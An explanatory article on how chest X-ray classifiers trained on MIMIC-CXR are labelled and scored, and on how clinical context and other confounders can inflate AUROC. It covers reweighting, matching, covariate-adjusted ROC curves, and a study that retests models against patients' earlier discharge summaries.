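# Confounders and shortcut learning in chest X-ray classifiers: what scores on MIMIC-CXR do and do not measure

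## How chest X-ray classifiers are trained and scored

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, with a higher score meaning that the finding is more likely. Researchers train neural networks on large collections of past X-rays, then compare the scores with what radiologists reported about X-rays the networks have not seen. On public collections, the agreement is good enough that some papers have compared the networks with practising radiologists. But part of the agreement can come from things other than visible disease, such as the patient's history, a tube that a surgeon has already put in, the scanner, the hospital, or the patient's age, sex or race. A network that relies on these can do well in a test and still fail on the patients for whom a doctor most needs help.

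### MIMIC-CXR

Much of the research uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, count 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, or about three and a half studies per patient. A study is one examination, usually a frontal and a side view, with one written report. The team identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016 and gathered all the chest X-rays those people had at the hospital in the same years. A third of the images are portable X-rays, which staff typically take at the bedside of patients too ill to stand.

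The radiologists wrote their reports during ordinary care. Before they looked at the images, the hospital's system gave them a short text on the patient's underlying condition, the reason for the examination, and earlier images for comparison. In a sample report from MIT's published documentation, the referring doctor asks about pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). In the "findings" section, the radiologist reports a large new effusion on the left, a small one on the right, opacities in the right lower lobe, and no pneumothorax (air in the same space). The "impression", the summary at the end, is "Large left pleural effusion".

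A second public database, MIMIC-IV, holds the same hospital's electronic records, covering 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Patients keep the same code number in both databases. To protect privacy, the team shifted each patient's dates by a random interval, but kept that interval the same across all of that patient's records, so researchers can still tell which hospital stays came before a given X-ray. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion set of 331,794 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves to record the reason for admission and the course of treatment. Few other X-ray collections let researchers reconstruct what a doctor could have known before the X-ray. However, only patients with an earlier stay have an earlier summary, so this kind of analysis covers a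 narrower group of patients.

### From report to label

Training requires a yes or no for each finding, but the reports are prose. Two rule-based programs, NegBio and CheXpert, convert the reports into labels. Most studies use the output of CheXpert, which Stanford researchers wrote for their own X-ray collection of the same name. CheXpert searches the text for phrases that stand for a finding ("ptx" counts as pneumothorax), then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain from the words around it. If a report mentions a finding more than once, a positive mention outranks an uncertain one, and an uncertain one outranks a negative. The fourteen labels are twelve findings, one label for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024) documents the current release, in which each label is 1 for present, 0 for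 absent, −1 for uncertain, or blank if the report doesn't mention it.

Blanks are very common, partly because the software reads only the impression when a report has one. The sample report above therefore gets a positive label for effusion and a blank for lung opacity, although the radiologist noted opacities a few lines before the impression.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, give the label counts for the training portion. For pneumonia, 15,769 reports are positive, 24,205 are negative and 17,789 are uncertain, while close to three quarters of all reports have no pneumonia label. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), 45,088 reports are positive and only 937 are explicitly negative, because radiologists seldom write that a patient has no atelectasis.

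How researchers treat blank and uncertain labels therefore matters a good deal. They usually count every label that isn't positive as negative. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) follows earlier work in doing this, so its pneumonia "negatives" include patients in whom a radiologist ruled pneumonia out, patients in whom nobody raised the question, and patients whose radiologist could not decide. In the counts above, the undecided group is larger than the positive one. *RTEX*, a study of automatic X-ray captioning, counted uncertain labels as positive, while *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced the software, compared several treatments and found that different ones worked better for different findings.

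The software also makes plain mistakes. Johnson's team checked it against 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, with 1 as perfect) for detecting that a report mentions a finding was 0.97 for effusion and 0.96 for pneumonia, but 0.46 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central outline of the chest. For recognising that a mention of pneumonia was uncertain, CheXpert's F1 score was 0.47. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report labelled as pneumonia even though its impression reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Even a label that matches the report may not match the image, because radiologists who see only the image often label it differently.

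### From image to score

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, is still a standard choice; both Wang's and Fytas's teams use it. The image goes in as a grid of grey values, and successive layers condense it into a list of numbers that summarise its features. For each finding *k*, a last layer takes a weighted sum of those features, *z*, and a sigmoid function squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

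*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The network scores each finding separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and one patient can score high for both effusion and pneumonia.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy. For one finding in one image, the penalty is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is the label (1 or 0) and *p* is the model's score. If the label is positive, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The formula contains only the score and the label, so any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label lowers the penalty, whether the pattern is fluid in the chest or a mark in the corner of the film.

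Researchers test a classifier on patients kept out of its training. Wang and colleagues split their images by patient, with 167,291 for training, 21,239 for tuning and 20,770 for testing, so no patient appears in more than one set. All three sets still come from the same hospital, with the same machines and practices.

### Metrics

Suppose a model scores eight patients for pleural effusion. Three have it, with scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Five do not, with scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

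AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The three positives and five negatives here form 15 pairs. The positive patient at 0.90 outscores all five negatives, the one at 0.70 outscores four and the one at 0.40 outscores three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

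To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, called the operating point, above which the model reports the finding. At a threshold of 0.60, the model catches two of the three effusions, a sensitivity of 67%, and correctly clears four of the five other patients, a specificity of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises sensitivity to 100% and cuts specificity to 60%. AUROC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, although a hospital has to use just one.

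Calibration is how well the scores match actual probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients who score around 0.3 have the finding. Wang and colleagues measure calibration with the adaptive calibration error, which sorts patients by score into groups of equal size and compares each group's average score with its share of positives. With two groups of four, the upper group in the example averages 0.725 while half of its patients have an effusion, a gap of 0.225. The lower group averages 0.25 and one of its four patients has an effusion, so there is no gap. The error is the mean of the two gaps, about 0.11. Halving every score would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the patients would stay in the same order.

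AUROC also ignores how common a finding is, provided that positives and negatives keep the same spread of scores. Fytas and colleagues chose it for that reason. This makes figures from different test sets easier to compare, but it hides how many alarms are false, which a doctor would notice at once. At the operating point with 67% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a model applied to 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have the disease, flags about 47 of the 70 along with 186 people without the disease, so about four in five alarms are false.

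### What the scores look like

The table shows Wang and colleagues' test AUROCs for DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR. Next to them is the share of images in their whole dataset that have a positive label, calculated from their counts.

| Label | Meaning | Positive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | fluid around the lung | 23.0% | 0.92 |
| Support devices | tubes, lines, pacemakers | 22.0% | 0.91 |
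| Edema | fluid in the lung tissue | 11.2% | 0.89 |
| Pneumothorax | air around the lung | 3.3% | 0.88 |
| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid or pus | 4.0% | 0.82 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | 19.0% | 0.81 |
| Pleural other | other changes of the lung's lining | 1.1% | 0.81 |
| Atelectasis | partial collapse of a lung | 18.1% | 0.80 |
| Lung lesion | nodule or mass | 3.1% | 0.76 |
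| Lung opacity | any abnormally dense area | 21.5% | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia | infection of the lung | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | widened central outline | 2.6% | 0.71 |
| Fracture | broken bone | 1.8% | 0.68 |

These scores are typical for the dataset. The 2020 model whose training recipe Wang's team followed scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher on the labels reported for both. The order of the scores is roughly as expected, since a large effusion is easy to see, while pneumonia can look like several other conditions and radiologists express uncertainty about it.

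A score of 0.92 may partly measure diagnostic skill, but it does not mean the classifier is right 92% of the time. Several papers have compared such models with radiologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on ChestX-ray14, another public collection, and reported that it detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", based on comparing its F1 score with those of four radiologists. *CheXpert* compared its best model with three radiologists on five findings. Rafferty and colleagues (2025) begin by granting that such models can approach a radiologist's performance, then list reasons to distrust the test sets.

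### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable associated with both the image and the disease label, so it can link the two even without any visible sign of the disease. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a confounder. It works on the test data but fails when the confounder is no longer associated with the disease.

Before MIMIC-CXR was released, reviewers checked 6,900 images for private information. Their concerns included lettering in the image itself, such as "MICU" for medical intensive care unit. If patients in that unit have edema more often than others, being in intensive care is a confounder, because it is associated with both the letters in the image and the label in the report. A network that raises its edema score when it detects the letters has found a shortcut. This would raise the network's AUROC in a test on other patients from the same hospital. It would not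 help at a hospital whose machines print no ward names, or within the unit, where every patient's film has the letters and doctors still need to know who has edema. Nobody has shown that a MIMIC-CXR model uses this shortcut, but using it would lower the training penalty.

Clinical context is the most important confounder for MIMIC-CXR, and it is harder to point to on a film. It is what doctors know about a patient before anyone reads the X-ray, such as earlier diagnoses and treatments. The pre-test probability is how likely doctors would judge a finding to be from that context alone. Someone with years of heart failure is more likely to have edema today, and may also have a pacemaker and a large heart, which are both visible on the X-ray. A network could use those signs as evidence of past heart failure and predict edema from that history without detecting any fluid.

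A single AUROC therefore combines three questions. One is whether the model ranks cases correctly, which AUROC measures directly for patients like those in the test set and labels made in the same way.

The calculation uses only the network's scores and the labels, so its result doesn't show whether the network relied on visible disease. A network that detects fluid could in principle get the same result as one that detects ward lettering and pacemakers.

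Whether a model's output gives a doctor new information depends on what the doctor already knows as much as on the model. Wang and colleagues argue that a model's clinical value rests partly on reading direct signs of disease, since a clinician already has the patient's history. But a model that correctly detects an effusion provides no new information if the patient's doctors are already draining it. And when a patient arrives unconscious and without records, a score based on a pacemaker and an old surgical scar may be informative, even though the model has not detected the disease itself.

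## What a confounder does to a test score

Statisticians draw the relation between a disease, a patient's history and an X-ray as a diagram with three variables: *Y* for the label (1 or 0), *C* for the clinical context and *X* for the image. An arrow runs from *Y* to *X* because fluid in the chest changes the image. Another runs from *C* to *X* because a pacemaker or an old scar changes it too. A line joins *C* and *Y* because patients with certain histories have the disease more often. A network receives only *X*. It can infer *Y* from the direct signs of disease, or it can take a shortcut by inferring *C* from the image and using *C* to predict *Y*.

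Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a strict version of this diagram. They assume the confounder and the disease are correlated but neither causes the other, as when the hospital with the sicker patients happens to own a different scanner. They also assume the disease affects the image only through certain features, and that the confounder doesn't change how those features look. When the confounder is clinical context, the first assumption fails, because heart failure causes edema. The second can fail too, and whether it does determines how much we can conclude from retesting a classifier.

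### AUROC as a sum over pairs

Because AUROC is a share of pairs, it splits exactly according to where the two patients in each pair come from:

AUROC = Σ P(*C* = *c* | *Y* = 1) × P(*C* = *c*′ | *Y* = 0) × AUROC(*c*, *c*′)

The sum runs over all combinations of *c* and *c*′. AUROC(*c*, *c*′) is the chance that a positive patient from group *c* scores higher than a negative patient from group *c*′, with a tie counting as half. The two probabilities in front of it, multiplied together, give the share of positive–negative pairs that come from those groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the formula for two groups and credits Kallus and Zhou (2019) with the cross-group terms.

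In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half are high-risk based on their history and half are low-risk. The disease is present in 400 of the high-risk patients and 100 of the low-risk patients, so 80% of the 500 positives and 40% of the 1,500 negatives are high-risk. If each positive patient is paired with each negative one, the positive patient is high-risk and the negative one low-risk in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6). The reverse is true in 8% of pairs, and both patients are in the same risk group in the remaining 44%.

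Now suppose a model detects only the risk group, perhaps from pacemakers and surgical wires, and gives all high-risk patients one high score and all low-risk patients one low score. It ranks 48% of pairs correctly, ranks 8% incorrectly and ties on 44%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, even though it cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one in the same risk group.

No other score based on the risk group alone could do better. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) derives the ceiling for any program that receives only a grouping variable. Such a program does best by scoring each group according to its share of positives. Finer groups can raise the ceiling. A real medical history distinguishes far more than two levels of risk, so it can support a score higher than 0.70.

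The score also depends on which patients are in the test set. In a clinic where every patient is high-risk, all pairs fall within one group and the same model gets 0.50. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows that the mix of patients can even change which of two models scores higher. In one constructed example, a model ranks patients perfectly inside each of three equal groups, but its overall AUROC is only 0.67 because it scores everyone in one group above everyone in the next. A Model with an AUROC of about 0.71 inside every group beats it overall. The same kind of reversal occurred in real data, a language model's saved answers on four tasks. In 66 comparisons between methods of estimating the language model's uncertainty, one method won within every task but lost under some mixture of the tasks.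 Separate AUROCs for each subgroup are useful, but they do not settle which model is better overall.

A confounder can also hide a model's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a model with an overall AUROC of 0.5 may still have that ability within the groups. If a model in the example separated sick from healthy with an AUROC of 0.95 within each risk group, but ranked every low-risk patient above every high-risk one, its overall AUROC would be 0.50.

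### Reweighting and matching

Researchers have two common ways to remove the correlation between context and disease in a test set. Both change which patients count toward the score and leave the model unchanged.

Reweighting gives each patient a weight that depends on the label and the context:

*w*(*y*, *c*) = P(*y*) / P(*y* | *c*)

In the example 25% of all patients have the disease. A high-risk positive gets a weight of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and a low-risk positive gets 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. High-risk negatives get 1.25 and low-risk negatives 0.83. The surprising patients count for more and the expected ones for less. After weighting, the 400 high-risk positives count as 250 patients and so do the 100 low-risk positives, while the negatives in each group count as 750. The disease is now equally common in both groups. To get the new AUROC, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its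 two weights:

AUROC*w* = Σ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ 1[*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ] / (Σ *w*ᵢ × Σ *w*ⱼ)

Here *i* runs over the positives, *j* runs over the negatives, *s* is the model's score, and the bracket equals 1 when the positive patient scores higher. Makar and colleagues instead use the same weights to train a network as if the confounder and the label were independent.

Matching pairs each positive patient with a negative patient who has the same context, then drops the remaining negatives. This keeps all 500 positives, 400 of the 600 high-risk negatives, and 100 of the 900 low-risk negatives. The negatives then have the same mix of high and low risk as the positives, whereas reweighting gives both classes the mix of the whole population. Wang and colleagues apply both methods to MIMIC-CXR, using a pre-test probability estimated from earlier hospital records as the context.

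The table shows how each method redistributes the pairs. It then gives the AUROC on each kind of pair for the risk-group model and for a second model, described below, that responds only to signs of disease.

| Positive patient | Negative patient | Original share | Reweighted share | Matched share | Risk-group model | Disease-sign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | High-risk | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
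| High-risk | Low-risk | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Low-risk | High-risk | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Low-risk | Low-risk | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| **Overall AUROC, original** | | | | | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| **Reweighted** | | | | | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| **Matched** | | | | | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The risk-group model drops to 0.50 under either method, which is the result one would hope for.

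The calculation assumes that P(*X* | *Y*, *C*) stays fixed, as Wang and colleagues state formally. Among patients with the same label and the same context, the mix of X-rays is the same before and after the adjustment, and only the number of such patients changes. In the table, the shares change but the two columns on the right do not. The assumption causes no trouble when the adjustment only reweights existing results, but it may fail when someone uses the adjusted score to predict performance at a hospital where history and disease are unrelated, because that hospital's high-risk patients might look quite different.

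Weighting also requires every combination of label and context to occur in the data, since it can't supply healthy high-risk patients if the test set has none. Rare combinations get very large weights. For a finding present in 7% of patients, a positive patient whose history implied a 0.1% chance would count as 70 people, and a few such patients could change the result substantially. Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1% for estimated probabilities. If the estimate of P(*y* | *c*) is poor, some of the link between history and label remains after weighting.

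### A fall without a shortcut

The disease-sign model ignores pacemakers, lettering and everything else that isn't a sign of disease. Its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of four kinds of patient:

- low-risk negatives average 0
- low-risk positives average 1.5
- high-risk negatives average 1.0
- high-risk positives average 2.0

High-risk patients who don't currently have the disease still score fairly high, because years of illness have left their lungs looking a little like diseased lungs. The disease also stands out less in them, by 1.0 instead of 1.5. None of this comes from a shortcut, since a radiologist would find the same patients difficult.

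For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/√2), where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the means of the positives and negatives and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula gives the last column of the table. Weighting that column by the original shares gives an AUROC of 0.84, by the reweighted shares 0.79, and by the matched shares 0.77.

Reweighting lowers the score of a model that uses no shortcut by 0.05, and matching lowers it by 0.07. Both reduce the share of the easiest comparison, a sick high-risk patient against a healthy low-risk one, from almost half of the pairs to a quarter or less. Matching lowers the score more because it shifts most of the weight to comparisons between high-risk patients, where this model is weaker.

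A network that uses a shortcut can have the same average scores as the previous network, which doesn't use one. Its disease signal could average 0 for all negatives, 1.5 for low-risk positives and 1.0 for high-risk positives. It could then add one point whenever it detects a pacemaker, which in this example every high-risk patient has and no low-risk patient does. Its average scores would be 0 for low-risk negatives, 1.5 for low-risk positives, 1.0 for high-risk negatives and 2.0 for high-risk positives, the same as before. With the same spread, every AUROC would also be the same, and no statistic calculated from scores, labels and risk groups could distinguish the two networks.

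Under the assumptions of Makar and colleagues, a fall would prove that the model uses a shortcut. If the signs of disease look the same whatever the confounder, a model that uses only those signs has the same spread of scores in every group. All four entries in its column of the table would be equal, and changing the shares would have no effect. Whether a fall reveals a shortcut therefore depends on whether the confounder alters the appearance of the disease or of its absence. It is at least plausible that the brand of the scanner mostly doesn't, but this is hard to believe of a history of heart failure. Wang and colleagues accept that their own results could be due either to reliance on a confounder or to high-risk negatives being harder to classify.

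A drop all the way to chance is much harder to attribute to difficult patients. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its AUROC for fracture was 0.78, and 0.76 on a test set matched for age and sex. Matching for body mass index, pain and a recent fall as well lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order lowered it to 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. A model with much sensitivity to the fracture itself should have scored higher on that last test. The researchers had shrunk each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and then condensed it to ten numbers, which may have left little of the fracture to detect.

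A matched retest that shows no fall in score is weak evidence that a model is free of confounding, because matching tests only for the matched variables and anything correlated with them. If the researchers had matched only on age and sex, they would have seen almost no fall. They also retested another group's hip-fracture model, trained on Australian data, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer variables to match on.

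### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Biostatisticians encountered this problem in blood tests well before anyone applied deep learning to X-rays. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein used to screen for prostate cancer, rises with age, and so does the risk of the cancer. If a study compares all men with cancer to all men without it, PSA's score therefore partly reflects how well it separates older men from younger ones. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed comparing people with and without a disease who match on covariates such as age.

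An ordinary ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as one threshold, shared by all patients, varies. The covariate-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold for each group, chosen so that every group has the same false positive rate, and plots the share of all sick patients who test positive against that rate. Another way to compute it is to replace each sick patient's score with its percentile among healthy patients in the same group. In the running example, a score of 1.5 is at the 93rd percentile among healthy low-risk patients but at the 69th among healthy high-risk patients.

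The area under the adjusted curve is an average of the AUROCs within the groups, weighted by how the sick patients divide among them:

Adjusted AUROC = Σ P(*C* = *c* | *Y* = 1) × AUROC(*c*, *c*)

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, interpret this weighted average as the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one with the same covariate value. It therefore excludes pairs of patients from different groups. On this measure, the risk-group model gets 0.50 and the disease-sign model gets 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.78.

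That is slightly more than its 0.77 on the matched test set, and the gap illustrates a warning from Janes and Pepe that matching does not by itself adjust for the covariate. An ordinary AUROC on matched data compares every positive with every negative, not just those within a matched pair, and in the example 32% of those comparisons are still between different risk groups. Janes and Pepe report that the unadjusted curve from a matched study is biased downwards. The remedy is to compute the AUROC within groups even after matching.

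Reweighting has a similar weakness. Janes and colleagues give an example in which a marker is equally accurate at two centres but its values run higher at one. When 83% of patients at the high-scoring centre and 36% at the other have the disease, the pooled curve overstates the marker's accuracy within each centre. If the share is 50% at both, the curve understates that accuracy, because a healthy patient from the high-scoring centre can outrank a sick one from the other. Reweighting deliberately equalises the share of patients with the disease across groups, so part of a drop in the test score after reweighting can come from differences in baseline scores between groups rather than lower accuracy within them.

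*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) describes another case in which the pooled ROC curve is too low. In this case, the patients whose marker values are highest for reasons unrelated to disease are also the most likely to be healthy. Confounding can raise or lower a score, although the usual worry with chest X-rays is inflated scores.

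### When context helps and when it misleads

The risk-group model can still be useful. If it gives high-risk patients a 40% chance of disease and low-risk patients a 10% chance, both figures are correct, and they are better than giving everyone 25%. Using context improves the predictions of a program that works alone, such as one that sorts a queue of X-rays without access to records. Badgeley and colleagues make the same point about fully autonomous screening. The improvement depends on history and disease being related in the same way where the program is used as in its training data. A biological link, such as the one between heart failure and edema, is more likely to hold at another hospital than a link that depends on the choice of scanner.

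The risk-group model's score can mislead a doctor who already knows the patient's history. High-risk patients make up 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so a high score has a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, a doctor multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. Starting from the overall rate of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the doctor arrives at 2 to 3, which is the correct 40%. But a doctor who has read the notes starts at 40%, and multiplying by 2 again gives odds of 4 to 3, or 57%, when the true figure is still 40%. For a low-risk patient, counting the history twice in this way turns a correct 10% into less than 4%.

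Double counting can happen without a shortcut. Suppose the disease-sign model gives a high-risk patient a score of 1.5. Among high-risk patients, that score is exactly as common in the sick as in the healthy, so the probability of disease should stay at 40%. But among all patients, it is about 1.65 times as common in the sick, and a doctor who applies that ratio after accounting for the history ends up at 52%. The error arises because the score and the history are correlated among patients with the same disease status, whatever the reason.

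The doctor should judge how strong the evidence is among patients with this history. For a doctor who does this, the disease-sign model raises the AUROC from 0.70 with the risk group alone to 0.85 with the best combination of the risk group and the model's score. The risk-group model would leave it at 0.70. Janes and Pepe call the gain in AUROC the incremental value and keep it separate from adjusted accuracy, since a test can do well on one and badly on the other.

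Badgeley and colleagues simulated the doctor's mistake with a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as though they were independent. Five patient variables alone predicted hip fracture with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the image model's score in this way raised the AUROC to 0.84, while a model trained on the image and the variables together, which could account for their overlap, reached 0.86. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it can miss some of the harm from this mistake. The doctor who believes 57% and 4% instead of 40% and 10% ranks the patients correctly but may still treat some of them wrongly.

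Radiologists do seem to make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a classifier's predictions. They described each radiologist's updating with a formula:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

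An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and works out the likelihood ratio given what they already know. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own information, an error called "signal dependence neglect". In this model, a reader who only underweights the AI never makes a worse decision for having seen its prediction. A reader who ignores the overlap sometimes does, and can even revise their estimate in the wrong direction when a prediction that looks like evidence for disease in general is evidence against it given what the reader already knows.

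## Retesting MIMIC-CXR models against patients' earlier hospital records

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a classifier's score on MIMIC-CXR reflects what a patient's doctor already knows. They estimated the pre-test probability of each finding from earlier hospital records, then tested how well an image classifier separates patients whose records predict the same probability. They posted a preprint in September 2025 and published the paper at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2026, after changing their interpretation of the results.

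### From discharge summaries to a pre-test probability

The method requires a discharge summary from an earlier hospital stay, so the team kept only X-rays of patients who already had one. This left 209,300 images, a little over half of MIMIC-CXR. They divided these patients at random instead of using the dataset's standard split, and the test set has 20,770 images.

Splitting by patient matters for text as well as for images, because doctors often copy paragraphs from one summary to the next. A text classifier trained on a patient's other stays might identify the patient from the repeated text. The team also split by patient when choosing and calibrating the text classifiers, training on four fifths of the patients and checking on the remaining fifth, five times over.

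The summary of a hospital stay can also leak information about that stay's X-rays, because it is written after them and often gives their results. The team therefore used only summaries that predate the X-ray in question. These can still describe older X-rays, which is fair because the patient's doctor could have read about those too.

To turn a summary into a probability, the team removed punctuation and common words, then ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model that converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each summary, and averaged again if a patient had several summaries. For each finding, they trained ten standard kinds of classifier to predict it from these averages and kept the kind with the best cross-validated AUROC. They then adjusted the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

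The averaging is crude because it gives a summary from four years ago as much weight as one from last month, and it can obscure a single line about a lung nodule among pages about a hip replacement. Wang and colleagues call the resulting accuracy a lower bound on what the records could predict, and some of their additional results support this.

### What the old records predict

Without any image, the text classifiers predicted the label of a future X-ray with an AUROC of 0.765 for lung lesion, 0.751 for edema and 0.592 for pneumonia. These differences make medical sense because a tumour or a failing heart is usually still there at the next visit, while most pneumonias clear up.

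To find out which words mattered, the team trained a second set of classifiers that are easier to inspect, using only counts of the 8,192 most frequent words. These scored slightly lower, at 0.759 for lung lesion, 0.717 for edema and 0.550 for pneumonia. For edema, the most influential words include "lasix" and "furosemide", two names for a drug that makes the body shed fluid, along with "congestive" and "failure". For lung lesion, they include "metastatic", "oncology" and "nsclc", short for non-small-cell lung cancer. For pleural effusion, they include "thoracentesis" (draining the fluid through a needle) and "pleurx", a drainage catheter that patients can use at home.

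The rankings show how strongly each word influenced the prediction, but not whether it raised or lowered it. Some of the lists are mostly noise. The list for fracture has two clock times among "rib" and "clavicle", and the list for "pleural other", whose classifier had an AUROC of 0.577, includes "hearing", "crohns" and the antidepressant paroxetine. Wang and colleagues write that clinically meaningful words appeared consistently for every label, which overstates how meaningful the "pleural other" list is.

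Two patients illustrate the extremes of the word-count classifier's predictions for effusion. One had previously come to the hospital with a "massive pleural effusion", and doctors put in a chest tube and drained about a litre and a half of fluid. The classifier gave this patient a 92% chance of an effusion on a later X-ray, and the label was positive. The other had previously come in with chest pain and vertigo, but had clear lungs and a normal X-ray. The classifier gave this patient a 0.03% chance of an effusion, and the label was negative.

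For lung lesion, the old records predict the label about as well as the image model, which has an AUROC of 0.756. A stronger text classifier, built with XGBoost, outperformed the image model without using the X-ray, reaching 0.800 for lung lesion and 0.737 for fracture, where the image model reached 0.681. An AUROC of 0.756 for lung lesion is therefore not evidence, by itself, that a model adds anything to the patient's file, though these results don't prove that the image model relies on history.

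Badgeley and colleagues had found something similar with hip fractures. Hospital variables alone, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction. Comparing a model trained on the records with one trained on the records plus the image is the most direct way to find out what the image adds. Matching and reweighting address the same question by changing the test set.

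Both need a good pre-test probability, and its quality varies a lot between findings. The word-count classifiers are well calibrated, with an average error below 0.02 for every finding. But a well-calibrated classifier can still be nearly useless if it gives everyone roughly the same probability. The Brier skill score measures how much a model reduces the squared error of its predictions compared with assigning every patient the overall rate. The reduction was 13% for effusion but only 0.3% for pneumonia, so grouping patients by their pre-test probability of pneumonia barely separates those at higher risk from those at lower risk.

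### The image model in low-risk and high-risk patients

For each finding, the team sorted the test images by pre-test probability and scored DenseNet-121 separately on the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. For edema, the AUROC was 0.900 in the lowest quarter, 0.887 in the middle half and 0.812 in the highest quarter. The AUROC also fell between the lowest and highest quarters for effusion (from 0.942 to 0.876), atelectasis (from 0.831 to 0.738) and cardiomegaly (from 0.809 to 0.728).

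All of the thirteen findings except fracture had a lower AUROC in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. For pneumonia, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.708 to 0.693, as one would expect when the records contain so little information about it.

The pattern doesn't depend on the language model, because sorting patients by the word-count probabilities gives nearly the same result (0.908 to 0.826 for edema). It also holds for ResNet-50, a different image network, whose scores were lower overall and fell from 0.860 to 0.756 for edema and from 0.860 to 0.747 for effusion.

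Performance declines with risk when measured by ranking, but not by every metric. By the Brier skill score, DenseNet-121 did better on edema in the highest-risk quarter (0.187) than in the lowest (0.085), and the same was true of effusion and pneumothorax. In a group where almost nobody has the disease, predicting "almost certainly not" for everyone is already hard to improve on.

Wang and colleagues also divided patients more crudely, by whether an earlier summary mentions the finding at all, which a doctor could check without a computer. All thirteen AUROCs were lower for patients with a previous mention. Three of the differences were significant: atelectasis (0.757 versus 0.831), lung opacity (0.724 versus 0.768) and cardiomegaly (0.787 versus 0.819).

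The search behind this division only matched strings of letters, without checking for negation, because the CheXpert software was too slow for long summaries. "No pleural effusion" therefore counts as a mention of effusion. "Infection" anywhere in the body counts towards pneumonia, and a "massive" effusion counts as a mention of a lung mass because the search matches parts of words. Such errors make the two groups more alike, so the real differences are probably larger.

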